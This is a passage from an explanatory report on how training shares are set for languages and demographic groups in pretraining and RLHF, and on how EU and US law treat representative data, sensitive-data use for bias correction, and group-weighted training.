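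### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues also raised the number of non-English languages from 25 to 400. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English. They divided the rest among the other languages, either in proportion to the available text or by temperature sampling with a power of 0.3. The table shows the results for English.

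| Other languages | English loss, proportional | English loss, temperature | English test score, proportional | English test score, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With proportional shares, adding 375 languages did not measurably affect English, and the average loss on the other languages already in the mixture stayed stable. With temperature sampling, the English loss rose slightly and the loss on other languages rose by up to about 0.1. English test scores were 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with temperature sampling, depending on the number of languages. The researchers attribute this to less text in related languages such as German and French. That explanation is incomplete, because with 25 languages the English loss was almost the same under both methods.

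These results seem to contradict ATLAS because ATLAS assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training data. It implies that a developer who goes from 25 languages to 400 needs about twice the parameters and 7.5 times the data. If the total amount of text stayed fixed, each original language would keep only a sixteenth of its text. With proportional shares, the new languages bring so little text that the original ones lose almost nothing. Temperature sampling produces shares between equal and proportional, and its penalty was also in between. Foroutan and colleagues also attribute the penalty to low-quality text, which temperature sampling repeats more often.

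A model can serve newly added languages poorly even when adding them doesn't reduce its accuracy in the languages already in the mixture. A language with a tiny proportional share competes little with the others because the model hardly trains on it. A developer can truthfully say that a model covers 400 languages without losing accuracy in English, even if the model is almost useless in the language with the smallest share.

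Foroutan and colleagues also tested introducing languages in stages, for example with English alone for the first quarter of training. The order changed how the loss developed, but the average loss on the smaller languages ended up about the same. The loss on English ended lower in some schedules, mainly because those included more English in total. The researchers did not test a schedule that ends with equal shares, as TildeOpen's does, so order may still matter in that case. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers say the results need checking at larger sizes.

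### When the English penalty disappears

In a study of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, the effect of adding other languages depended on model size. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on English captions alone with models trained on captions from around the world, 44% of which were in English. Some worldwide runs kept the total number of image-caption pairs fixed, which cut the number in English. Others used 2.3 times as many pairs, so that the model saw as many English pairs as in the English-only runs. The table shows accuracy at classifying photographs with English labels, and average accuracy with labels in 280 languages.

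| Model | Captions | Pairs seen (billion) | English labels | 280 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | English only | 13 | 79.5% | |
| Smaller | Worldwide | 29 | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Larger | English only | 13 | 80.4% | |
| Larger | Worldwide | 13 | 79.5% | 47.1% |
| Larger | Non-English only | 17 | 71.4% | 49.9% |
| Larger | Worldwide | 29 | 81.3% | 50.2% |

The smaller model lost 0.7 points in English even though it saw as many English pairs, which suggests that it lacked capacity. The larger model lost 0.9 points when the total stayed fixed, but gained 0.9 when it kept all its English pairs. The full worldwide run beat the one without English in both columns, so English captions also helped the other languages a little. Only the larger model with 2.3 times as much training avoided a loss in English. The study compared only two sizes this way, so it can't show where the loss ends for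 other kinds of model.

The loss in accuracy also depends on what the test measures. With the total fixed at 13 billion pairs, switching from English to worldwide captions lowered the larger model's accuracy on the standard English test by 0.9 points but raised its accuracy at recognising landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8%.

### Letting an algorithm choose the shares

A developer can use software to search for the mixture with the lowest average loss instead of setting shares by hand. The result depends on how much each group counts in that average. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that four well-known methods all amount to minimising the plain average of the group losses. The methods differ in how they predict the effect of a mixture, but they all count each group equally, as the rule of equal shares does. One of them, DoReMi, grew out of the worst-group approach, but the way it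 updates the shares also amounts to minimising the plain average.

The groups in these experiments are sources of text, such as scientific papers, books and computer code. Whoever draws up the list of sources decides how much each kind of text counts, because splitting one source in two makes it count twice.

In tests on six combinations of sources, none of the earlier methods consistently beat equal shares, which require no search. Chen and colleagues' own method beat equal shares on all six, but by a small margin and with models of only 160 million parameters.

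Other methods let the developer set the weights openly. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the shares that minimise:

total = (weight of language 1 × loss on language 1) + (weight of language 2 × loss on language 2) + …

To predict the loss on each language, they first measure how much text in every language helps with every other. They then calculate a language's support by multiplying each language's training share by how much it helps, on a scale where the most helpful language scores 1, and adding up the results. They treat the loss as proportional to this support raised to a small negative power.

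A simplified example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose two languages, A and B, are equally hard to learn, and the power is −0.1. The table gives B's best training share.

| Weights in the total | A and B don't help each other | Each helps the other half as much as itself |
|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 10% | 12% | 0% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 50% | 50% |

With weights of 90% for A and 10% for B, B gets no training text if the languages help each other. A token of A helps A fully and B half as much as a token of B would, and A's loss has nine times the weight, so adding text from A always reduces the weighted loss more than adding text from B. B's loss is then about 7% higher than if all the text were in B, while A's loss is at its lowest. With equal weights, both losses are about 3% above their lowest level. In this example, B gets text only if its weight exceeds about 32%. An algorithm that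 accounts for help between languages can therefore give a small language no training text, because its speakers already benefit somewhat from text in the large one.

Cao and colleagues suggest that a developer could base the weights on how much text exists in each language. That would favour the languages that already have the most text, whereas weights based on the number of speakers could give very different shares. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* gives all the weight to a single target, such as one language, and looks for the mixture that works best for it. In each case, someone has to choose the weights, and the search can then find good shares for them.

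### The 2026 language coalition

More text would make some of these choices easier. On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to improve AI in under-represented languages. Its 60 partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026). The week before, the foundation had warned that if a pregnant woman in Malawi said her waters had broken, a model might take her to mean that she had "thrown away water". Chichewa from Malawi was the smallest group in the web collections that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled.

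The joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal for the next five years. By then, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in current models should be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". Over the next year, the partners intend to speed up work in four areas:

- building open collections of language data;
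- measuring progress with benchmarks;
- turning the data into models and applications;
- reaching people safely, with protection for privacy, consent and control over data.

The statement contains no commitment on training shares. It sets no minimum share for any language, no limit on English and no maximum error for any group, and it doesn't call for companies to publish their shares. It does call for making sure that model developers use the new data and benchmarks, but doesn't specify how much weight the data should have.

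Open data will help most where a shortage of text limits a language's share. In the UniMax example, doubling the text in language W would double its share from 4% to 8%, because the cap on repetition limits how much its existing text can be used. Doubling the text in Y would not change its share, since Y already has enough text for an equal share. If a language has plenty of text and still gets a small share, only the developer's choice of weights can change that.

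## Whose preferences count in human feedback

After a language model is trained on large amounts of text, its developer usually tunes it to give answers that people like. Raters choose the best of two or more answers the model gives to a prompt. Their choices become training data, so each group of raters has an effective share in it. If most raters belong to one group, the model mostly learns what that group likes.

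### From choices to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

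The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability of preferring answer X to answer Y = e^(score of X) ÷ (e^(score of X) + e^(score of Y))

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but uses the same formula.

The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to pooled choices learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.

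Suppose 70% of raters belong to group A and always prefer a short answer, while 30% belong to group B and always prefer a detailed one. The short answer wins 70% of the comparisons, so its score is higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Step 3 maximizes the score, so without the penalty, the model always gives the short answer and group B never gets the detailed one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that even a bare majority would have the same effect, so a tiny change in the mix of raters can reverse the outcome.

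The penalty softens this. If the original model gave both answers equally often, then after tuning:

odds of a short answer = e^(score difference ÷ β) = (A's effective share ÷ B's effective share)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the model gives the detailed answer.

| Effective share of B | Detailed answers, β = 1 | Detailed answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
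| 30% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |

With a β of 0.1, a common setting, a quota that raises B's share from 30% to 40% barely helps B, but one that raises it from 45% to 55% nearly reverses the outcome.

Real raters are less consistent, but the larger group's preferences can still dominate. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, then measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

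| Ratio of raters | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2:1, the reward model already predicted the smaller group's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

### No common standard of accuracy

When a model predicts recovery times, groups can agree on each patient's true recovery time. But with human feedback, raters can disagree about whether the same answer to the same prompt is good. When they do, a group's error can only mean how often the model departs from that group's preferences. Aggregate error is then the average disagreement with the model, and how much accuracy is lost by changing the groups' weights depends on whose judgments are in the test set. More data would allow a more precise estimate of how much raters disagree, but wouldn't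 resolve the disagreement.

In the 70/30 example, always giving the short answer disappoints 30% of people. Kim and colleagues propose a method that gives each group's favourite answer at a rate closer to the group's share of the population. With exact proportions, the model would give the short answer 70% of the time and disappoint 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of people. Group B, the 30%, would get its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. If both groups care equally, the worst-group rule would give each answer half the time and disappoint 50% of people.

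Comparisons can also hide how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose members of A value the short answer at 0.6 and the detailed one at 0.5, while members of B value them at 0 and 1. The average value is 0.42 for the short answer and 0.65 for the detailed one, yet the short answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that choices reveal something about the strength of a preference when people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally. Choices reveal nothing about it if everyone always picks their favourite.

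### Recruiting raters by quota

Few public datasets record enough about raters to show which groups they belong to. Two that do are PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) and Meta's Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
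| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Feedback | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 233,319 comparisons |
| Quotas | UK and US samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity; similar numbers from each world region elsewhere | Subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, with 2,215 people in total |

PRISM recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The UK and US samples each needed at least 300 people. For the rest of the world, it ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate, and it balanced each study by gender where possible. The raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Meta hired its raters through a data-labelling company, and two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

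PRISM raters mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about how important it is for a model to reflect their values, which they rated 54 on average. Factual questions have a common standard, and giving more weight to a group that believes something false would make the model less accurate. Groups may also agree on matters of conduct. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters and found similar tendencies across the demographic groups it recorded.

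To test what happens when only some people choose a model, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from the UK and US samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked that model. Panels drawn from a single group tended to pick models that people outside it liked less. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people in the US sample picked models that the whole population liked slightly more but non-white people liked less. Looking only at the average would therefore miss the loss for the minority, as it can with ordinary training data. The panels chose between finished models, so the test doesn't show how much the mix of raters changes a model during training.

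Zhang and colleagues found that language models' answers vary less than people's preferences, which no quota of raters can fix. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries, people varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. The 21 language models in the study almost always gave secular answers in English. A set of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional one only about 15% of the time. Similarly, if a model gives only short answers, group B can't show that it prefers detailed ones, however heavily its ratings are weighted.

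Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Models tuned on these varied answers expressed a chosen set of values better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while those tuned on ordinary samples did little better than chance. The experiment shows the effect of the available answers, not the mix of raters, because an AI judge made all the choices. The researchers used the same approach to generate answers for Community Alignment.

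### Experiments that change the raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black raters'.

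These results show that a group's preferences affect the model, but not that one group gives better feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by a single standard, although the raters disagreed about that standard. Black raters, for instance, gave the same answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than white raters did. A model tuned on Black raters' feedback might score higher if Black raters judged it.

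How the developer combined conflicting ratings mattered more than the raters' sex. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned models, averaging the ratings of each answer lowered it by 22.9, and replacing them with the majority's view lowered it by 15.8. Majority voting removes the minority's judgments before any group weights can take effect.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested quotas and weights on the same data. They set quotas so that a panel of PRISM raters would match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. A lottery chose 145 people, the largest panel that could meet the quotas. It made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, the same worst-first approach that lexicographic fairness takes to group errors. They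 tuned one model on the panel's choices alone and another on all raters' choices, weighted by each rater's chance of selection.

The models were tested against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions and judged the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the panel version beat the version tuned on all PRISM raters without weights in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat that same unweighted version in 52.0%.

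The larger figure is weak evidence that demographic balance helps. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible panels, the panel method minimises the same loss as the weighted method. The panel's extra advantage must therefore come from something else, such as which 145 people the lottery chose or training on a much smaller dataset. The panel supplied a tenth of the comparisons, so in the same number of training steps the model trained on each one about ten times as often. The researchers retrained the panel version for fewer steps and it still ranked first, but they tested only one panel. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US sample. The 52.0% is a better guide to the effect of reweighting, although that version also gave prolific raters less influence than the unweighted one did.

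### Weighting the worst-served raters

MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-group rule to preferences. Its objective is to make the lowest group reward as high as possible, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The method doesn't require group labels:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
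4. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest average score, update the language model to raise that score, and repeat.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with single reward models in three tests, each with a different pair of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the tuned model over the original. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the 10:1 condition, and the second is for the other group.

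| Test | Single reward model, 10:1 | Single reward model, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Compared with the 10:1 reward model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and the majority's by 0.5 to 2.4. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of raters, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the group that was the minority at 10:1 gained 2 to 8 points and the other group gained 0.8 to 1.9. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

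Neither group lost, which suggests that their preferences were partly compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones that suited both groups. In the 70/30 example, no answer suits both groups, because B can gain only if A loses.

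The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Adding five to every score in A's reward model would leave its predicted choices unchanged but make A seem better off. The developer therefore needs a common scale to decide which group has the lowest reward, and can't get one from the choices alone.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the largest group loss under DPO or a similar method, without separate reward models. Its algorithm updates the group weights during training, much as group DRO does, and corrects for group size so that small groups don't fall behind just because they appear less often in training.

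Ramesh and colleagues tested their algorithm on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries with the worst predictions and less to the other three. This lowered the worst-group loss and narrowed the gap between countries. The training data treated each country's most popular answer as the right one, so minority opinions within a country had no influence. The researchers warn that the algorithm's objective can reduce average performance and offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

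Their model also receives the name of the group with each prompt, so it can give each country a different answer and doesn't have to find a shared compromise.

### One compromise or several models

Giving each group its own answer avoids a conflict that reweighting can only shift between groups. In the 70/30 example, a single answer satisfies at most 70% of people, while separate answers satisfy everyone. Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with three groups of 20 raters, in which three separate reward models replaced a single one. Accuracy at predicting choices rose by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two groups the paper calls minorities and by 7.3 points for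 the third.

Personalisation may not require a separate language model for each group. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) compare the reward for each answer with past rewards from people with similar preferences. They report that this helps a model learn different preferences without losing general ability.

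One argument for a shared model is that personalisation requires knowing or guessing who the user is, which can mean collecting sensitive information or guessing wrong. Demographic groups are also only a rough guide to individual taste, since Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every group they compared. Dividing raters into more groups leaves less data for each, and ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations of membership.

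A stronger argument is that satisfying a user's preferences isn't always good for the user or for others. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want models to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. A model that adapted its factual claims to each group's beliefs might please everyone while misinforming some of them. A common standard is better justified for facts and protection against harm than for length or tone.

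Brodkey and colleagues combine the two approaches by training one model that accounts for a user's groups, even when they overlap, and limits how far any answer can move from a shared default. If the limit is zero, everyone gets the default. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, they divided the average rating each group could get from the best single policy for that group by the rating it actually got, so a ratio of 1 would match the best policy. For the worst-served group, the ratio was 1.28 when everyone received the same mix of coffees and 1.08 with their method.

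The mix of raters matters even when answers are personalised, because the model still has to learn what each group likes. In Brodkey and colleagues' theory, the guarantee for a group depends on the expected number of raters from that group. A group that makes up 3% of raters therefore needs a total sample about ten times as large as a group that makes up 30% to get the same guarantee.

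## What the law requires and forbids

A developer who recruits raters by ethnicity, or gives one group's examples more weight, needs to know whether the law requires this, forbids it or leaves the choice open. In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI systems will have to use data that suit the groups their systems affect. They may already use sensitive personal data to correct bias, under strict conditions. US federal law imposes no such general duty, and the Justice Department argues that a state that pushes developers to take race or sex into account in their designs is forcing them to discriminate.

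### Representative data under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main duties on providers, who develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market, rather than on deployers, who use them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A general chatbot usually isn't, so its developer has no duty under these rules to train on more Yoruba data or recruit a wider range of raters.

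Article 10 covers the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must take account of the place and setting of that use. A provider can meet these standards by combining several datasets.

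Article 10 therefore limits the choice of target population. A provider can't defend a dataset by showing that it represents the most profitable customers if the provider also sells the system for use on other people. The dataset with 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B would be hard to defend for a hospital where half the patients belong to B. If a tenth of the patients belong to B, the proportions are right, but 100 examples may still be too few to predict accurately for that group. Since the data must be "sufficiently" representative for the system's purpose, the requirement seems closer to having enough examples from every group (coverage) than to matching proportions.

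Providers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This can happen when a badly served group stops using a service and its share of the next dataset falls.

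Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets a provider use quotas, resampling, loss weights or none of these, as long as the data meet the article's general requirements. It does not prescribe a training share, a loss weight or a maximum group error. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but they are late. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to data governance for use until they are ready.

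Counting the examples from each group would not show how much weight each group has in training. If a provider collects 500 examples from each of groups A and B but gives B's examples one ninth of the loss weight of A's, B's effective share is 10%. The provider's data practices must cover "relevant design choices" as well as measures against bias, so a regulator could probably ask about such a weight. But the article's explicit standard of representativeness applies to the datasets, not to the weighted loss that training minimises.

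### When Article 10 applies

Providers of hiring systems would originally have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Official Journal, where EU laws appear, published it on 24 July 2026. It sets these dates:

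| High-risk system | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that are already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row leaves a large gap. A company could start selling a hiring system trained on no examples from group B in November 2027, and keep selling the same design for years without having to meet Article 10. Laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply. If the company later wanted to retrain the system on a better mix of groups, it would have to work out whether that counted as a significant change. If it did, the system would become subject to the full requirements, which could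 discourage the company from fixing it.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To set a weight for an ethnic group, a developer has to know which examples come from that group. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so weighting by them is subject only to the ordinary rules on personal data.

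Until July 2026, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to correct bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The newly covered organisations may act only against biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The European Union's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could exclude some groups from public services. Article 4a does not require these organisations to look for bias.

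In every case, the processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the sensitive data, and the organisation protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
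- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or once their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 required only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and the European Parliament insisted on strict necessity. The EU's data protection bodies had also recommended the stricter test in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

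Strict necessity has no numerical threshold, but the first condition gives some guidance. Suppose a hospital suspects that a model makes more errors on an ethnic minority. If an anonymised dataset is enough to measure the gap, the hospital doesn't need its own patients' ethnicity to detect it. To correct the gap with a loss weight, however, the developer must know which training examples belong to the minority. Even then, the developer might struggle to justify collecting everyone's ethnicity if last-layer retraining would be enough, because that method needs group labels only for the held-back examples.

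The conditions on access and deletion protect the people in the data, but they also make a correction harder to check. The developer can't give the group labels to an outside researcher, and once it has deleted them, it can't recompute each group's errors on the same people.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, well before Article 10 takes effect. The European Union set the earlier date so that providers could look for bias while preparing to comply.

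Article 4a settles a data protection question, but not whether EU equality law allows a developer to treat groups differently during training. Lawmakers evidently expected some corrections to take account of group membership, because providers must mitigate bias and may process data on ethnicity to do so. But EU courts have limited preferential treatment in other settings. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were under-represented. The ruling is at most an indirect guide to weighting training data, because a weight that makes a diagnostic model more accurate for women does not decide who gets a job.

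### Reporting on groups in medical data

A company that sells a model for detecting disease in chest X-rays will have to meet Article 10 of the AI Act from August 2028 if the model is a high-risk medical device. The duty may turn out narrower than written, because the Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit parts of the Act where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission can consider medical-device law, and must specify the limits by 2 August 2027.

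Voluntary guidance is more specific about what to report. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2024, with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. It recommends that people who assemble health datasets document who is in the data and what its limitations are, and that people who use the data check how a model performs for different groups. The project regards every dataset as limited, so it treats missing information about limitations as a weakness in itself.

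For the X-ray model, this could mean reporting how many patients of each sex, age band and ethnic group the data contain, how the hospital recorded ethnicity, and how often the model errs on each group. A buyer could then compare that mix with the mix of its own patients. The recommendations have no legal force and don't set a quota.

The evidence on medical images supports asking for a report of errors by group instead of fixing a group's share of the training data in law. In tests by Alloula and colleagues, a legal minimum share for women would have made a difference for skin lesions but hardly any for chest X-rays. A report of errors by group would be useful for both.

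### Unequal treatment and unequal results in US law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, in a case about an employer that required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them, and Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. An employer can defend a practice that harms one group more by showing that its business needs it, but a worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an effective alternative that would do less harm.

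Neither doctrine requires training data to contain particular groups in particular proportions, but both can affect the choice of weights, and can do so in opposite directions. Suppose an employer screens applicants with model 1, which wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants from group B and 5% of those from group A. A rejected applicant from B could point to model 2, which the developer trained with a larger weight on B, as a less harmful alternative. Model 2 wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants from B and, if B makes up a tenth of the qualified applicants, raises the overall error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. But if the employer switches to model 2, a qualified applicant from A who is rejected and would have passed under model 1 could complain that the developer had taken race into account.

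### Are group weights quotas?

The argument that weighting groups in training data is unlawful draws on a lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI law. That law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, lending and education. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April.

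*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes two claims in the government's complaint. The first is that the law compels discrimination, because liability for disparate impact would in practice force companies to treat people differently by race and sex. The second is that the law authorises discrimination by exempting systems whose only purpose is to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

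The complaint is about a state law, not about any company's weights. Extended to training data, its reasoning would go as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids a state to treat people differently by race or sex without a very strong justification, even for a good cause. Federal statutes also forbid private employers to discriminate on these grounds.
2. Nearly every model produces some differences between groups, so a company that is liable for unequal results will try to remove them.
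3. To do that, the company has to design its system with group membership in mind. The complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, predicts that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
4. Raising a racial group's effective share from 10% to 50% is different treatment by race, and a fixed target share is a quota.
5. A state therefore may not require such weights, and a company that uses them is breaking the law itself.

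Liability probably would not force a company to remove every difference. Colorado required reasonable care, not equal results, and federal law lets employers defend practices they need. The government replies that companies would change their systems anyway, before any court found them unlawful. This is plausible, since a cautious company may prefer changing a model to defending it in court.

A company can sometimes reduce a difference between groups without using group weights, by dropping a filter that removes one dialect more often than others, recording a missing medical measurement, or using a more flexible model. It may have to look at results by group to find the problem, but it can then fix it while treating every training example alike.

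The main objection to calling a loss weight a "quota" is that it reserves no places. In admissions or hiring, a quota does reserve places, so one person gets a place and another loses it because of race. A model trained with loss weights applies the same rule to everyone. If a hospital replaces model 1 with model 2 for diagnosis, the errors on A and B change, but nobody sets aside any number of diagnoses for B. On this view, weights change a model's accuracy without allotting benefits to individuals. A quota for collecting data also reserves places, but only in a dataset.

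The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* gives this reply some support. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few of the top scorers were from minorities. The Court ruled against the city, but added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing training weights is more like designing a test than discarding its results, because it happens before anyone applies. An opponent can answer that counting examples differently by race is not the kind of design the Court had in mind.

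The reply is weaker when a model's errors affect who gets something scarce. In the hiring example, model 2 wrongly rejects nine more people from A for every 1,000 qualified applicants, and each of them loses a chance at a job. Congress has also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. A developer who changes the weights doesn't adjust scores afterwards, but the new weights still change the scores applicants get.

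The purpose of the weights also matters a great deal. A developer who weights B to match the people served is trying to reduce errors for a stated population. Weighting combinations of group and outcome so that the model predicts success equally often in each group is much closer to a quota, because the aim is equal results, especially if the groups' true success rates differ.

The Justice Department also argues that weighting makes models less truthful. When it announced its intervention, it quoted an official who said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results" (Justice Department, 2026). This is partly a factual claim, and the evidence is mixed. In Asiaee and Aryan's tests, requiring equal rates of positive predictions lowered accuracy, while weights that moved the data closer to the target population slightly raised it.

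In *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies that changed data to make models fairer. Only six focused on acquiring new data, while the other 35 worked on existing data, for instance by reweighting or cleaning it. They note that correcting a model's outcomes creates tension with discrimination law, and argue for addressing bias in the data instead. But the legal question remains, because reweighting by race is also race-conscious. Collecting more examples from group B without discarding any from group A should be easier to defend, since it adds information and need not make the model worse for anyone.

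### Federal orders and Colorado's new law

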